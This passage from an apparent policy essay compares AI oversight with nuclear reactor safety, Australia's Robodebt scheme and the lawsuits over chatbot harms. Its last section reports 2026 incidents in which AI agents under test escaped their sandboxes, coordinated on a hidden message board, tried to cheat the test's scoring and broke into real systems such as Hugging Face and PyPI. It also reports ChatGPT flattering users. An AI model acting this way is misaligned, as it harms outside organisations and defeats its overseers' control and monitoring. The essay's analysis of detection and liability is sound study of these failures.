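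One measurement, the rate of cooling water lost to unidentified leaks, did change during those years. The NRC allowed a plant to lose up to one gallon a minute this way. Until mid-1998, Davis-Besse lost about 0.06 gallons a minute. The rate then rose as high as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty valve, whose leak masked the smaller one in the lid. After workers repaired the valve in 1999, the rate settled between 0.15 and 0.25, roughly three or four times its old level. Inspectors knew this but did not pursue it, because the figure was far below the limit. A stricter rule required a shutdown within 36 hours for any leak from the reactor vessel itself, but staff could apply it only once they knew where the water was coming from.

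A limit based on the plant's own history would have worked better. An alarm set at twice the usual leak rate would have sounded in 1998 and kept sounding after the repair. Such an alarm should trigger a search for the source rather than an automatic shutdown, since a small leak may well come from somewhere harmless, such as a valve.

Workers could see other signs without instruments. They seldom had to clean the building's air coolers before 1998, but between late 1998 and May 2001 they cleaned acid deposits off them 28 times. Filters that normally lasted a month clogged hundreds of times and contained rust particles. In 1999, NRC inspectors described the filter problem as a "distraction to plant personnel". A company official says that in 2000 he showed one of the two resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember the photographs but said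 he would not have thought them important.

The on-site inspectors saw almost everything but did not know what it meant, and the information never reached a specialist who might have understood it. This is the main weakness of on-site inspection. The regional office had unfilled posts and was busy with plants it considered worse. The NRC rated the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions. Since the early 1990s, the industry and the NRC had also believed that staff would notice a leaking nozzle before the acid did much damage. AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them in a similar role, and those evaluators will also need to know which oddities matter and whom to tell.

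### Why the NRC agreed to wait

In spring 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks that ran around its nozzles instead of along them, so a nozzle could snap off. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect them by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it shut Davis-Besse down for refuelling at the end of March. The NRC drafted an order to close the plant but then compromised on mid-February.

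The NRC had no written guidance for deciding when a plant must shut down, so it used its guidance for licence changes to estimate the risk of an accident during the delay. The General Accounting Office found that the estimate was too low, and that even that estimate exceeded the risk the NRC normally accepted. The NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once in its 28 years, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

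Money may have played a part. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reported that the NRC's inspector general had concluded that staff allowed the delay largely because of what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. In the finding on costs, reproduced in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to OIG Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the inspector general added that considering them was in keeping with an official goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on plant owners. The NRC's chairman, replying on behalf of all the commissioners, rejected most of the findings as "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" (Meserve, 2003).

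The NRC was also relying on false information. FirstEnergy later admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing that the plant was safe to run into 2002.

Workers discovered the hole partly by luck. The plant shut down on 16 February, and workers found cracks in the nozzles. During a repair in early March, one nozzle tipped over, which could not have happened if the steel around it had been sound. They cleared away the acid and found the hole. The NRC later estimated that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months, though the estimate was very uncertain. If the lower figure was right, FirstEnergy's original plan would have left a margin of about two weeks.

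The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) lists the penalties. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, and in January 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution. A jury convicted two people of concealing facts and making false statements, and acquitted a third. The two who were convicted received probation and fines of a few thousand dollars. The NRC also banned four people from nuclear work for five years, but later settled with two of them and lost its case against a third.

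The penalties were small beside the $640 million that the two-year shutdown and repairs cost FirstEnergy. The company spent about $550,000 a day on replacement electricity during a normal refuelling, so an extra two-week shutdown for an early inspection would have added about $8 million. As at Knight Capital, the owner already had a strong financial reason to be careful but misjudged the danger.

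The NRC responded by ordering regular inspections of vulnerable lids, including tests that detect cracks before they leak. In 2010, one of these inspections found flaws in 24 nozzles on Davis-Besse's replacement lid, but only a little acid and no serious damage to the lid. The cracks had appeared unusually fast, and the inspections still caught them in time. That is good evidence for inspecting on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for someone to recognise a warning.

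### Faster licences

Since 2024, American reforms have concentrated on the first of the four tools. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, changed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) fees and required it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The fee changes took effect in October 2025, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). President Trump's Executive Order 14300, from May 2025, went further by requiring the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to cap its fees. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* reported that the NRC finalised the caps in June 2026, so applicants now know the most they could pay for a review.

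Quicker licensing would have made little difference at Salem or Davis-Besse, because both faults developed after the reactors had their licences. The rule on backup shutdown is also still in place, and as of the government's August 2026 online edition, its text had not changed since 2007. A less prominent but more relevant part of the executive order told the NRC to make its inspection programme less burdensome, with final rules due in November 2026. Cutting paperwork could free inspectors to look at the plant, but Davis-Besse was inspected too little, and its inspectors were already ignoring problems that looked minor.

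### Capped liability and shared insurance

Neither accident produced a claim from the public, but the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 would have applied if one had. Private companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could cost more than they owned and more than any insurer would cover. Congress capped their liability to encourage them to invest, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains.

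The money comes in two layers. Each plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the covered reactors, including those with no part in the accident, pay up to $158 million per reactor in yearly instalments. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 such reactors, which makes

*$500 million + 95 × $158 million ≈ $15.5 billion*

A possible surcharge of 5 percent on the second layer brings the total to about $16.3 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to review the accident and do what is necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation" (quoted in *Senate Report 109-99*), but it has not set aside any money. The largest American test so far was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which cost the insurers about $71 million and never reached the second layer. Japan's Fukushima disaster in 2011 has cost its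 operator more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, several times the $16.3 billion American total.

Critics see the cap as a subsidy that makes owners less careful, as Shavell's model predicts for any limit below the full harm. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell valued the cap at about $22 million a year per reactor in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. Defenders reply that owners already have plenty to lose, and that companies have a reason to watch each other because they must pay for each other's accidents.

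The invented figures used earlier suggest that both sides are partly right. A firm that stood to lose $5 billion spent $39.1 million on care, while the ideal was $69.1 million. Suppose the $5 billion is a reactor, the company's only asset, and an accident would destroy it. If the company could also pay its $158 million share of the pool, it would spend $39.4 million on care, only $0.3 million more. Abolishing the cap would not help much, because the company would still be judgment-proof. The pool ensures that victims receive far more than one company could pay, but it makes owners more careful only if insurers or other owners insist on it.

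### Trout's case for insuring AI

Trout thinks that insurers would insist, and proposes a version of the nuclear system for the most advanced AI. Developers would be liable for an AI catastrophe even if they had been careful, but only up to a limit. The liability would be exclusive, so victims could claim from the developer but not from its suppliers or customers. Developers would also have to buy insurance for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, so a near miss like Davis-Besse would count.

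Trout's argument depends on what insurers do before an accident. Nuclear insurers have studied the risks, inspected plants, advised owners on preventing losses and lobbied for stricter rules. An insurer's caution matters most when several companies are judging whether a model is safe, because the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to release it first. Trout presents insurance as an aid to regulation, not a replacement for it.

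The nuclear pool would be hard to copy. It spreads a large bill over 95 reactors, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Five companies would have to pledge $3 billion each to match the second layer. The richest could afford that, but a disaster serious enough to need the money might also wreck the value of the whole industry. Tran also warns that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". Unlike a reactor accident, a false belief that spreads through millions of conversations has no location and no release of radiation to measure.

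Davis-Besse is also a reason not to expect too much of insurers. The plant had compulsory insurance throughout the years when the acid was corroding its reactor lid, and the insurance did not prevent the damage.

### Does an AI system have a safe state?

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) finds nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. Critics of such comparisons point out that nuclear weapons have clear physical constraints and centralised control, which AI lacks. *Catastrophic Liability* responds that its comparison is with civilian power stations. This response supports the comparison reasonably well for insurance but less well for automatic shutdown, because a reactor's shutdown system depends on known physics, measurable limits and a safe state to return to.

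Engineers could calculate from known physics that Salem had about 100 seconds. Hotter water also usually weakens the chain reaction, which helps slow an accident. Nobody can make a similar calculation of how long a faulty AI agent will take to do serious harm. Developers can only test the agent and hope that the tests resemble real use.

Measurable limits are easier to find for what a system does. A company can count the money its agent spends, the files it deletes or the computers it connects to, and cut the agent off at a preset number. There is no comparable measure of whether the agent's advice is making a user's judgement worse.

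Even a stopped reactor is unsafe without cooling, because its fuel still produces about 6 or 7 percent of full heat just after shutdown and more than 1 percent an hour later. At Fukushima, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for the cooling systems, and three cores melted. Engineers therefore have to provide for both shutdown and continued cooling.

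AI systems differ greatly in how far they meet these conditions:

| System | Can people predict its behaviour? | Is there a measurable limit? | Is there a safe state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a chemical process | The process, yes; the AI, only partly | Temperature and pressure | Yes, if the plant has a safe shutdown without AI |
| Share-trading agent | Partly | Losses and number of orders | Mostly, though its owner still holds the shares |
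| Agent with access to a company's computers | Poorly | Spending, deletions and connections | Only if it can stop halfway through a task and has started nothing elsewhere |
| Chatbot | Poorly | Few for gradual harm | Yes for future conversations, but not for past advice |
| Model that anyone can download | Poorly | None that covers every copy | No |

What counts as a safe state depends more on how people use a model than on the model itself. A model that is easy to switch off when it drafts letters may be dangerous to switch off when it assigns ambulances. An agent moving a company's records between two databases could leave them unusable if it stops halfway. Engineers can prevent this by dividing the job into steps that the agent either completes or reverses, so that every stopping point is safe. They have to do this before the agent starts, and a regulator could make it a condition of a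 licence.

A model that anyone can download has no equivalent of Salem's manual switch. One company can prevent the harm only until it releases the model, so testing before release has to protect against harm as automatic shutdown does in a reactor.

A safe state can also disappear gradually, as in the hospital imagined earlier, where doctors lose the ability to diagnose patients without AI. No alarm on the AI system would detect that change. The hospital could check for it by working without the AI one day every few months and measuring how many diagnoses its staff still get right.

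## Slow harms that reached the courts: Robodebt and chatbots

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government wrongly told about 433,000 people that they owed it money. An automated system that became known as Robodebt produced at least A$1.763 billion of unlawful debts, and the government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people. Beach (2026) called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment approving the latest compensation.

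Robodebt is a slow-building failure that has been through almost every stage of the legal process. Lawsuits claiming that chatbots fed users' delusions or encouraged suicide are much less advanced.

### How Robodebt created debts

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers often covered a whole year. Robodebt divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights, compared the average with what the person had reported at the time, and billed anyone who couldn't explain the difference.

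Suppose a man is out of work for half the year and receives $550 in each of those 13 fortnights. He then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Suppose also that the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. He has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But his $26,000 for the year averages out at $1,000 a fortnight, and on that income he would have been entitled to only $100. The system therefore finds that he received $450 too much, 13 times over:

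*13 × $450 = $5,850*

The scheme also charged a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the bill to $6,435. The error doesn't cancel out over the year, because he claimed nothing in the months when the average understated his income.

Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) describes how Deanna Amato learned of a $2,754 debt when the welfare agency, Centrelink, took her whole tax refund. Centrelink had sent eight letters to an old address. After she sued, it checked with her former employer and her bank and found that it had overpaid her by $1.48.

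Robodebt was simple automation, with no machine learning. It applied a fixed rule that officials had chosen, and its arithmetic was correct. It still matters for AI because automation let a bad rule affect many more people. Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer before claiming a debt. From September 2016, the new system sent 20,000 letters a week.

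AI can remove the same limit from work too complicated for a fixed rule, and its mistakes may be harder to spot. A lawyer could see the problem with averaging from a one-sentence description, but nobody can read a trained model's reasons that way. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to demand documents, recommended that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and that the government consider giving a body the power to audit them. The government promised a consistent legal framework for such decisions in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023).

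### Five years from first doubt to last debt

Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the royal commission's overview, which supplies most of the dates up to 2020.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers warn that averaging may conflict with welfare law |
| March 2015 | A cabinet committee approves the scheme from a proposal that doesn't mention averaging |
| July 2015 | The scheme begins on a small scale |
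| September 2016 | The online system starts sending 20,000 letters a week |
| December 2016 | Complaints fill the media, and the national welfare council writes to the minister |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member gives reasons why the debts are unlawful |
| April 2017 | The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, accepts the calculations |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advise in a draft that averaging is not permissible |
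| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, agrees |
| November 2019 | The government stops using averages alone and concedes Amato's case; other victims start a class action |
| Mid-2020 | The government promises to refund or cancel the debts |
| June 2021 | The Federal Court approves a settlement of $112 million |
| July 2023 | The royal commission reports |
| June 2026 | The Federal Court approves a further settlement of up to $548.5 million |
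| July 2028 | Expected end of payments |

People noticed Robodebt's problems quickly and were complaining within three months of the full launch. The royal commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. The government then took almost three years to decide to stop it.

Most of the damage came during that delay. The government counts 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 from 2017 onward, so stopping the scheme in January 2017 would have prevented about 81 percent of them. Not every review ended in an unlawful debt, but detecting the problem faster could have prevented far less harm than deciding faster to stop.

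### The warnings and what became of them

The department running the scheme had good data about its own system. In the 2015 trials, only about 40 percent of people responded to its letters, so it could have expected to use averages for most of the rest. By late January 2017, its figures showed that 76 percent of the people in the online scheme, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging.

Outside monitors depended on what officials told them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The department had paused the online system that January to make improvements, and resumed it after the ombudsman's favourable report. Ministers then cited the report whenever anyone questioned whether the scheme was legal. The ombudsman's inspection was probably worse than having none, because critics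 then had to argue against an official finding.

Advance approval had failed in a similar way. The same investigation found that another official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal for cabinet. Ministers could have stopped the scheme before it began, but according to the paper they were given, income would be assessed as before.

The clearest warnings came from the tribunal that hears welfare appeals. It questioned averaging in at least 424 cases, according to a minister's interview, the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The department corrected each person's debt but kept using the method for everyone else, and it didn't appeal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that an appeal would have made the cases public. First-level decisions were unpublished, so one person's win didn't help others with the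 same problem.

An automatic halt might have worked here, even though the harm was slow. The scheme could have been built to stop issuing debts whenever more than a tenth of them rested on averages alone, or after the tribunal had rejected ten for the same reason. Either limit would have stopped it by 2017. A false halt would have done little harm, since it would only have delayed the collection of debts that were already years old. But the department wanted the savings that such a limit would have threatened, so someone outside it would have needed to choose the threshold and control the restart.

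### What the courts achieved

Two people challenged their Robodebt debts in the Federal Court in 2019, and their lawsuits stopped the scheme within a year. In the first case, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not prove the debt. The department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. The government conceded the second case, Amato's, in November.

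The courts could have ruled much earlier if somebody had brought them a case. But the average victim had paid about $2,000, far less than it costs to sue a government, and few could work out from the letters how the debt had arisen. Both obstacles made a lawsuit unlikely, as in Shavell's model. Amato had free help from a legal aid body, and the class action relied on a law firm that agreed to charge nothing if it lost.

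Compensation took longer. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge thought the victims had a good claim to get their money back but a weak one for negligence, and doubted that the government owed them a duty of care. He also saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The $112 million settlement, which came on top of the refunds, left an average of about $260 for each of 394,000 people after $8.4 million in legal costs.

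Then the royal commission made public thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The 2026 settlement provides up to $475 million in compensation, more than four times as much as the first settlement. Most people who had paid money can take $1,750 without proving any further loss, or make a larger individual claim. About 125,000 claimants have registered (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). Much of the compensation resulted from the public inquiry, because the court could not have approved so large a sum on the evidence available in 2021.

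The New Daily (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That figure seems to add the two settlements to all the debts the government gave up, including about $1 billion it had never collected and was never owed. The harm to victims is harder to count, and some of it, unlike a wrong bill, can't be reversed. Beach wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt, and the new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after losing someone close to them in this way.

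Liability probably did little to deter anyone. In Shavell's model, a firm takes care because it pays for its own accidents, but taxpayers paid for Robodebt. The anti-corruption commission referred neither of the two officials for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

### Two speeds in one chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped a problem with ChatGPT in about four days. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend, users posted examples of the new version praising terrible ideas and agreeing with almost anything. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

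OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) why its checks had missed the problem. The update gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattery. A small number of users had tried the new version and liked it. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. Monitoring and a quick reversal limited the harm that pre-deployment testing had failed to prevent.

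The problem was easy to see because it appeared everywhere at once. Millions of people could compare Friday's ChatGPT with Thursday's and discuss what had changed. OpenAI could also restore an earlier version.

Harm from long conversations is different because a user who comes to depend on a chatbot, or whose delusion grows over months of agreeable replies, has no earlier version of the chatbot to compare it with, and no one else sees the conversation. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations afterwards and sued OpenAI on 26 August. That day, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer.

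Withdrawing the flattering update in April could not have solved this problem. Raine died two weeks before it came out, so it did not contribute to his death, even if ChatGPT did. Restoring the old version reversed a sudden change but did not stop any harm that version was already causing.

### Who could see the pattern

Only OpenAI could see all of these conversations. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

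These numbers measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not whether ChatGPT makes them worse. Many would have been just as unwell without it. To find out whether it does harm, OpenAI would need to compare groups of users, as it already does when it tests an update. If OpenAI gave a new version to a million users and left another million on the old one, about 1,500 people in each group would show signs of suicidal planning in a week, and chance alone would typically make the groups differ by about 55. If the new version raised the number by 10 percent, the extra 150 cases would probably stand out.

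Even that result would need careful interpretation. People might talk more openly to a chatbot that was helping them, so more of these conversations would not necessarily mean more danger. A longer study could follow volunteers and ask about their health, sleep and friendships. But a company has to decide to look for these effects, and before the April update OpenAI had measured whether people liked the model rather than how it affected them.

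The company may also have had warnings about individual users. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. If so, the flags resemble the 97 emails that Knight Capital's staff ignored before the market opened.

### The lawsuits

The first prominent case concerned Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of the characters. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her case to continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That protection would have made suing over the output much harder. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed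 to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

Seven more people and families sued OpenAI in November 2025. Four cases concerned suicides, and in the other three, users alleged that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. After a Connecticut woman's son killed her and himself, her estate sued in December, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his paranoia. Newer suits make similar claims. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a man who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, announced three more cases on 16 October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

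OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. In its answer to the family's suit, it argued that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

State governments joined in 2026. Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker early in the year. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that Florida alleges OpenAI ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company and deceived users about the danger. Less than two weeks later,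 a coalition of states was investigating OpenAI. The company told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the suits. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages users to harm themselves or others, while OpenAI tells the public that it is safe. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT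 safety risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It added that no system can be perfect and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes families in a San Francisco courtroom who are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible at all. There were 33 coordinated suits there by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). By then, Raine's parents had been waiting for 15 months. The states may wait longer. They adapted many of their claims from litigation against Meta over children's use of social media, which began in 2023 and which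 Meta settled in August 2026, for $18 billion according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

### Proving that a chatbot caused it

Robodebt's victims had little trouble proving what had caused their loss. The government had a record of every debt, the same rule had produced them all, and victims could use a payslip to show that the rule was wrong. A family suing over a suicide, by contrast, has to show that the chatbot contributed to a decision that may have had many causes.

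These families have better evidence than most victims of slow harm. A chat log preserves every message with its date, whereas an asbestos worker had no record of each fibre he breathed. If a chatbot discouraged a teenager from telling his parents how he felt, a jury can read the messages, but they can't show what he would have done without the chatbot.

The same problem is much worse for harm spread across all users. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. If ChatGPT's 800 million users were typical, some 72,000 of them would die this way every year even if it had no effect on anyone. Some would have discussed their plans with it, so even a long list of such cases can't show that it raises the risk. If it raised the risk by 1 percent, 720 more people would die each year, and a court looking at one death at a time would probably never notice. It might equally lower the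 risk by persuading some people to get help, and only someone with data on a great many users could find out which it does.

The states have an easier task than the families because a consumer protection case depends mainly on whether OpenAI misled people about safety. A state can win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. It can also sue when no victim has the money or strength to do so. These suits therefore work better for harm spread across many people, although they punish a company more directly for what it told the public than for what its product did.

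### Changes before any verdict

Chatbot companies changed their products long before any court found them liable. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after Raine's parents sued and released them on 29 September 2025, 34 days after the suit. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT with stricter limits for teenagers. Bloomberg Government reports that some companies have changed their policies to prepare for possible investigations.

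Journalists, regulators and legislators were also questioning OpenAI, and it might have built some of these features without the lawsuits. Still, it acted within weeks of an accusation, while the Australian government continued Robodebt for more than two and a half years after a tribunal member had explained why the scheme's debts were unlawful. A company can lose customers and investors, and publicity from a lawsuit reaches them immediately.

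Quick changes don't necessarily address the harm. Most of these measures protect children, who are the most sympathetic plaintiffs, but many of the people in the lawsuits are adults. Parental controls don't protect a 48-year-old whose chatbot agrees that he has made a historic discovery. A settlement can also leave the central question unanswered, as it did in the Character.AI case, and a company that pays one family after another may never have to show whether its product is safe. The Australian department handled its tribunal defeats similarly.

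Some of the states' demands go much further than these changes. Xinhua reports that they include restrictions on developing self-improving AI models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. Although the case began with how a chatbot talks to its users, a judge who granted this demand would in effect be running a licensing system for AI research.

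## AI agents in 2026: how quickly developers detected, stopped and disclosed failures

Between January and September 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computer systems without permission several times. The known intrusions mostly lasted hours or days, long enough for people to intervene, but the developers usually noticed only afterwards. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of them.

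Developers were still training or testing most of the agents before release, so a licensing system that begins when a company releases a model would not yet have applied to them.

### OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were meant to work alone in sandboxes, isolated computing environments without access to the open internet. They got out, used an improvised message board to share what they learned, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers exchange AI models and data.

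OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack mainly to attempts to cheat on the test. Most of the agents already had the right answers. They thought the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating, but it didn't check for cheating, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026), an average of about one every 25 seconds over the five days. Nobody could have checked every action by hand, but someone could have ended the whole test with a single decision.

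OpenAI had missed several warnings. One agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training. In late May, an internal team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access, but the managers who handled the next problem did not understand what this meant. On 4 July, the agents overloaded a shared server until it crashed. Security staff removed exposed login details and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

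Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI. It stopped the activity on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged, and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI traced an alert about unusual use of login details to its own agents, which had spent the previous six days breaking into its internal network. It began stopping the tests that day and linked them to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July.

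OpenAI therefore took ten days to detect the attack, then less than a day to begin stopping it. People could have prevented most of the harm, so this was not an abrupt failure. OpenAI already monitored many of its models with software that reads their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it wasn't running that software on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved that version using what it learned from the attack.

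### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all such tests the same day, and by 24 July had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, Anthropic's model, Claude, had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open.

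In the first incident, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target, and reached a database of real records. In the second, the model Mythos 5 published a harmful program on PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's security system automatically removed the program after about an hour, but 15 computers had already run it, and Mythos 5 used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. It may have stopped by luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic later reran it from earlier points in the attack.

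In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in records that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The Australian case is much less well documented. In June, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the authorities did not hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records.

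| Incident (2026) | Onset | Detection | Stop | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19 July | Attack ended 13 July; OpenAI began stopping tests 19 July | 20 or 21 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June | Unknown | Unknown | September | September |
| Anthropic: company with the target's name | April or later | 24 July | Unknown | 27 July | 30 July |
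| Anthropic: program on PyPI | April or later | 24 July | Program removed after about an hour; end of test unknown | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: research model | April or later | 24 July | Model stopped itself; date unknown | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | Unknown | By 9 September | 9 September |

Each of Anthropic's test runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. An alert within the first hour could have prevented much of that work, but Anthropic mostly checked a sample of its tests after they had finished.

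OpenAI and Anthropic told the victims of the incidents disclosed in July within about three days of learning what had happened, although by 30 July Anthropic still hadn't reached one of the three organisations affected. The Medicare delay is harder to judge because it is unclear when OpenAI learned of the breach. If it learned in June, it waited about three months to disclose it; if it learned in September, its monitoring had missed the breach for that long. Either way, the Australian government lost the chance to respond earlier. Prompt notice matters because stolen login details can be used until someone changes them, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion.

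### Failures before any release decision

A licence required only when a model is released would have come too late to prevent any of Anthropic's incidents, which happened during pre-release tests. OpenAI might never have needed such a licence for the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, because that model was an internal prototype it never intended to release.

Licensing also depends on tests to show whether a product is safe, but in this case testing caused the harm. A regulator that simply demanded more hacking tests before release would have created more opportunities for this kind of failure.

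The models were more dangerous in these tests than they would have been as products, because the developers had removed some protections to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same test. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked the company's first three incidents.

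OpenAI's own rules left a similar gap. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, required adequate safeguards before release for models with "High" capabilities, but required them during development only for models with more dangerous "Critical" capabilities. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers released models but only some of the risks from internal use.

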